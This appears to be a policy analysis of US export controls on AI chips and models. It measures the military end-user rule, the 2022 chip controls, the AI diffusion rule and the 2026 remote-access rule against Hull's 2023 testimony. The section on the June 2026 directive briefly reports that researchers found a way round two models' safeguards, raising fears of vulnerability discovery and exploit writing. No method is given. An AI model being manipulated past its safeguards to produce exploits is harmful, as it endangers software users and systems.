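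The military end-user rule of April 2020, which covered China, Russia and Venezuela, is an example of a control based on the end user. That December, after Hull had left, BIS published a list of 102 military end users, 57 of them Chinese. One was Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company that makes both military and civilian aircraft.

If BIS added speech-recognition software to the items under this rule, an American company could still sell it without a licence to an ordinary Chinese maker of kitchen appliances. The company would need a licence to sell it to the aerospace company, and officials would start from a presumption of denial, even if the buyer only wanted to dictate office memos. BIS would have to know who the military users are instead of deciding whether speech recognition is a military technology.

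Hull didn't explain why he doubted the approach, but elsewhere in his testimony he described military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, as among the hardest problems in export control. The policy blurs the line between civilian and military companies. The appliance maker could pass the software to the army, and software is much easier to copy than a machine.

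Exporters also had to investigate buyers who weren't on the military end-user list, and China can obstruct those investigations. Shortly before Hull testified, Chinese authorities raided the office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does this work. Hull wanted the government to respond by demanding more evidence from exporters before it let sensitive goods go to China.

BIS has since combined end-use controls, thresholds and destinations in one rule, though the rule covers computing power and not AI models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), issued in November, requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia,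 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, from the data-centre control because it considers them less of a threat. Hull drew much the same distinction with the phone assistant. BIS could set a threshold for the control because computing power is measurable, but the dangers of an AI model are much harder to quantify. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure in the chip rules.

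### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two AI models directly under export control. His letter to Anthropic, the American AI company, required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Officials feared that users could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

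Commerce often tells companies privately, in "is-informed" letters, that they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says these letters usually concern sales to particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chips, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented. Lutnick cited the interim-control power in section 1758 and BIS's power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

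Both grounds are open to challenge. BIS had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, though the diffusion rule had covered some model weights. BIS had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

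The use of section 1758 also fits poorly with what officials said afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). But as section 1758 is worded, interim controls are for technologies that agencies have already identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Commerce can impose these controls without writing a new rule, but it is much less clear that it can do so before the technology has been identified this way.

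Hull testified three years before these events, but they illustrate the difficulties he listed. Lutnick avoided defining dangerous AI by naming two products. The restriction then covered every foreign user and every purpose, so a Canadian using Fable 5 for legal work needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The military-intelligence power is an end-user control, but Lutnick used it to support a worldwide ban.

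The two sides also disagreed about how special the capability was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do just as well. If so, the order did little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Kessler said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the government does not publish such letters.

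The letter's main advantage was speed. Commerce acted shortly after the models' release, whereas the full section 1758 process might have taken months or years. But by Anthropic's account, this already meant recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. At the end of the month he withdrew the controls on both models after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

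Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't cooperate voluntarily before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use the 0Y521 holding category, as it did for the geospatial software, and publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. Companies would then know whether the controls covered their models, but BIS would have to define dangerous AI, which it had avoided doing by using the letter.

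## Hull's advice on chip controls and the AI diffusion rule

Hull was more confident about controlling chips than about controlling AI. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and by April 2023 he could cite some results. His testimony set out general principles, assessed the chip controls the Biden administration had imposed six months earlier, and proposed changes at BIS. The AI diffusion rule, which followed in January 2025, was a much broader attempt to control advanced chips, along with some AI models.

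Hull called export controls "a time-limited solution". A control can weaken every day as technology advances or as its targets find ways round it, so he wanted the government to combine controls with investment restrictions and with efforts to help the United States "run faster". He also thought the country could no longer keep many goods from its adversaries by acting alone. His motto was "multi- or plurilateral where we can, unilateral where we must". (A plurilateral control is one that a few supplier countries agree among themselves.)

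Hull said that national security "must always win" if a decision was close. He also wanted officials to be clear about the problem they were trying to solve and to avoid holding back innovation. Putting security first in close cases settles less than it seems to, because people who disagree about a control often disagree about what security requires. A company may argue, sincerely or not, that losing a market to a Chinese rival is itself a security problem.

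### The October 2022 controls and the allies

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It also applied a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule it had used against Huawei, to several organisations involved in Chinese supercomputing. American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, could no longer freely help Chinese chipmakers with leading-edge products.

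BIS said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, for example in electronic warfare and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. According to Hull, the equipment controls aimed to keep Chinese chipmakers two generations behind the leading edge. That September, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that a relative advantage was no longer enough.

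The United States imposed these controls alone, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most competitive chipmaking machines. Hull argued that without the support of the Dutch and Japanese governments, China could have bought machines from those companies. An American official acknowledged a deal with both governments in January 2023, and Japan announced its restrictions two weeks before Hull testified. Hull didn't expect either country to fully match the American controls, but thought that together they would hold back much of China's chip production.

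Hull said early signs were that the controls were working, though he admitted that comprehensive data weren't public. He also mentioned reports that, as a side effect, China was building more capacity for older chips (28 nanometres and above) and might flood world markets with them. His optimism was reasonable but premature. Huawei's 7-nanometre phone appeared four months later, although the company still can't make nearly enough AI chips.

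Some people wanted a fifth multilateral export-control regime to deal with China. Hull doubted that a regime based on consensus would work, because allies still disagreed too much about what to do. Some allies also lacked the laws to impose controls like the American ones. He suggested that Washington help them draft such laws and share intelligence with them.

Hull had more hope for small groups of suppliers, and cited the Huawei rules, the October 2022 controls and the controls on Russia, which more than 30 allies had joined or agreed to join. The Huawei rules are a poor example, because the United States imposed them alone. Hull himself explained that officials had studied the market and concluded that a unilateral control would work. In both the Huawei and October 2022 cases, the United States moved first and then needed its allies' help only where they could supply a substitute.

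### Subsidiaries and enforcement

Hull thought BIS had the burden "backwards" when it decided which of a listed company's subsidiaries to put on the Entity List. He wanted BIS to treat them all as listed and require exporters to make the case to Commerce if they wanted to sell to a harmless one. His model was the Treasury's sanctions office, which bars business with any company at least 50 percent owned by a sanctioned party. He would have accepted a similar threshold for BIS but preferred to cover subsidiaries regardless of the owner's stake.

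In September 2025 BIS adopted a 50 percent rule. Suppose BIS has listed a Chinese company that owns 60 percent of one firm and 40 percent of another. Under the old system, exporters could treat both firms as unlisted unless BIS had named them too. Under the 2025 rule, the first firm would face the same restrictions as its owner, but the second would not. Hull's preferred version might cover both, depending on how BIS defined a subsidiary.

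BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, as part of a trade truce with China. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), without giving a reason. So in December 2026 exporters are still working with the system Hull criticised.

Hull also wanted BIS to have more money and staff for enforcement, since it completed only about one end-use check for every forty licences. In his testimony, he called those licences "processed" in one place and "granted" in another. If the total includes refusals, the share of approved exports that BIS checked was somewhat larger, though still small.

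He compared BIS to the Treasury's terrorism and financial intelligence office after the attacks of September 2001, when the government knew about a problem and had to build the capacity to deal with it. BIS relied too heavily on manual research to prepare Entity List cases, and he wanted it to use AI and data analysis for more of that work. He also favoured using denial orders more often, which stop an offender from exporting anything from the United States.

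One problem Hull raised was that Chinese AI companies on the Entity List were reportedly renting restricted chips through intermediaries. More inspectors wouldn't have solved it, because if the chips are in a data centre in a third country, an inspector may find them exactly where the exporter said they would be. As with cloud software, BIS did not apply the EAR to remote use of computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS could close that gap only by changing the rules.

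### How the AI diffusion rule worked

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier chip controls had mainly targeted China. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. BIS also extended its foreign direct product rule for these chips to every destination, so making them abroad would not avoid the requirement.

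The exceptions depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany | No licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions | No licence for companies with headquarters here, if they stored the weights securely |
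| 2: all other countries outside Tier 3 | Approval likely until the country reached its cap, then refusal | Presumption of denial |
| 3: China, Russia, Macau and other countries, mostly under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany did not count as a Tier 1 buyer, because officials looked at its parent company. Hull had wanted something similar for the Entity List.

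BIS set the caps in total processing performance. Each Tier 2 country could receive up to 790 million units, or roughly 50,000 of the high-end chips of the time. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls and technology security.

Poland was in Tier 2. A Polish university could have ordered 1,000 chips directly from a supplier without a licence, because a buyer's orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year were exempt and didn't count towards the national cap. A Polish cloud company ordering 20,000 would have needed a licence and used up two-fifths of the cap. A second company's order for 40,000 would then have taken the country over the cap.

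Companies could get round the cap by becoming validated end users, meaning data-centre operators that BIS had vetted. They had to meet security standards and disclose any ties to governments or militaries in Tier 3. There were two kinds:

- National operators could come from any country outside Tier 3 and applied for one country at a time. White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put their limit at the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years.
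- Universal operators had to have their headquarters in Tier 1. One authorisation let them build data centres throughout Tiers 1 and 2, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

An American operator with a million identical chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the country's basic cap. It could have put at most 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries combined.

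The rule also created a control on model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That was roughly twice as many as the most advanced models at the time had used, so the control affected no existing model. BIS treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities.

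The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they had passed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The rule covered some closed models built by giving an open model a lot of further training. It also covered models that foreign companies had trained abroad on controlled chips.

### The arguments over the rule

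The Biden administration thought advanced AI could help hostile governments and criminals develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Sullivan wanted to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Controls on China alone couldn't achieve this if Chinese companies could smuggle chips from elsewhere or train models in foreign data centres. Buyers using the Tier 1 exception had to promise not to let companies from outside that tier rent enough computing power to train a controlled model.

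The worldwide requirement also gave BIS leverage. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that BIS restricted everyone first and then offered exemptions, so data-centre companies had a strong reason to accept its tracking and reporting requirements.

But Rhodium also thought the rule highly interventionist. It divided the European Union's single market by putting Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2. Some of the ratios and caps made little commercial sense, and Rhodium warned that they could become obsolete. If a new chip had twice the computing power, Poland's cap would have allowed only 25,000 of them, even as AI companies' computing needs grew.

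TechNet, an association of technology executives, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that overly broad controls would help foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, take markets from American companies. Its members stood to profit from selling more chips and computing services, but the risk was real, because a country that expects American limits has a reason to look for other suppliers. In 2025, however, China was poorly placed to win those markets, since Huawei couldn't make enough AI chips even for its home market.

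Complexity was another problem. Perkins Coie thought these export controls and their exceptions were arguably the most complicated BIS had ever issued. Harithas (2025) noted in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the government would now decide where countries could put their chips and how they must secure them, as well as how many they could buy.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS instead put more emphasis on its existing end-use and end-user controls.

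The formal rescission took another 18 months. Commerce at one point confirmed that it was preparing new AI export rules but denied that the diffusion rule was coming back (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). Meanwhile, BIS relaxed its policy towards China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

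On 19 November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for moving chips between companies during production. The same notice introduced the remote-access control and the licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion. Poland now has no chip cap, and a Polish company can generally buy 100,000 chips without an American licence unless it plans a use that BIS restricts.

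The new remote-access threshold of 12 million units is low compared with the old caps. It equals only about 760 of the chips that BIS used to illustrate the diffusion rule. BIS also adds together linked data centres that work as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Buyers with American parent companies do not need a licence for the five countries, but their suppliers must report the shipments.

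The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had predicted that the Trump administration would face the same security pressures as its predecessor, and on remote access it did. But BIS doesn't seem to have led the response. BIS (2026) itself said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Bessent had made his complaint about Commerce and Megaspeed only days earlier.

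### Hull's employers

Hull is not known to have commented publicly on the diffusion rule. He was probably still leading trade policy at Amazon Web Services when BIS issued the rule, and had probably moved to Samsung by the time Kessler stopped enforcing it.

As an American operator, Amazon's cloud business could have applied for universal status, but it would then have had to keep half of its advanced computing power in the United States and stay within the rule's limits abroad. The rule would also have given it an advantage over cloud companies headquartered in Tier 2 countries, which could get only national status.

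Samsung's interests were different. South Korea was in Tier 1, so Samsung could have bought chips for its own use without a cap. But it also makes memory for AI chips, and limits on Nvidia's sales of those chips would have limited demand for the memory. Samsung also manufactures chips that other companies design. That business is affected by the production exception that BIS kept in 2026 and by the stricter checks BIS introduced for foundries whose customers lack BIS approval. These interests are inferred from the rules and don't show what either company asked the government to do.

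### The rule against Hull's 2023 criteria

This comparison uses the criteria in Hull's testimony, but its conclusions are not his. The diffusion rule's structure resembled the approach he had called the "easiest" for AI, which combined controls on users with technical thresholds for certain destinations. But he was discussing exports that might help China's military and intelligence services, while BIS applied its thresholds to most of the world.

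The rule did worst on cooperation with allies. The White House said it had consulted them over the previous ten months, but Washington alone decided each country's tier. Hull did accept unilateral controls where the market made them workable. By that standard, the chip caps were defensible for a few years, because buyers had few alternatives to American chips. They would have become harder to defend as Chinese production grew.

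BIS handled foreign availability better in the control on model weights than in the chip caps. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt, so American companies wouldn't have needed licences for models no better than those anyone could download for free. The chip caps had no such adjustment, and Hull had warned in 2023 about how quickly fixed thresholds become outdated.

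He had also warned that advance notice encourages stockpiling. BIS gave companies four months to comply, citing ECRA's principle that rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely" (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Buyers in Tier 2 could have used those months to order chips before the caps applied. But companies could hardly have complied immediately with such a complicated rule.

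Enforcement would have been difficult too. Hull thought BIS already faced a "deluge" of licences, and the rule would have added applications from much of the world. The exemption for small orders would have made most of these applications unnecessary, and vetted operators would have done some of the monitoring themselves, but BIS would still have had to inspect data centres in many more countries.

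The November 2026 rule is narrower and closer to Hull's preference for controls based on the user. It also depends on knowing customers' ownership, since a data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, has to find out whether a customer's ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS now expects exporters to trace ownership when Chinese companies rent chips, but the rule that would require them to do so for the Entity List remains suspended.
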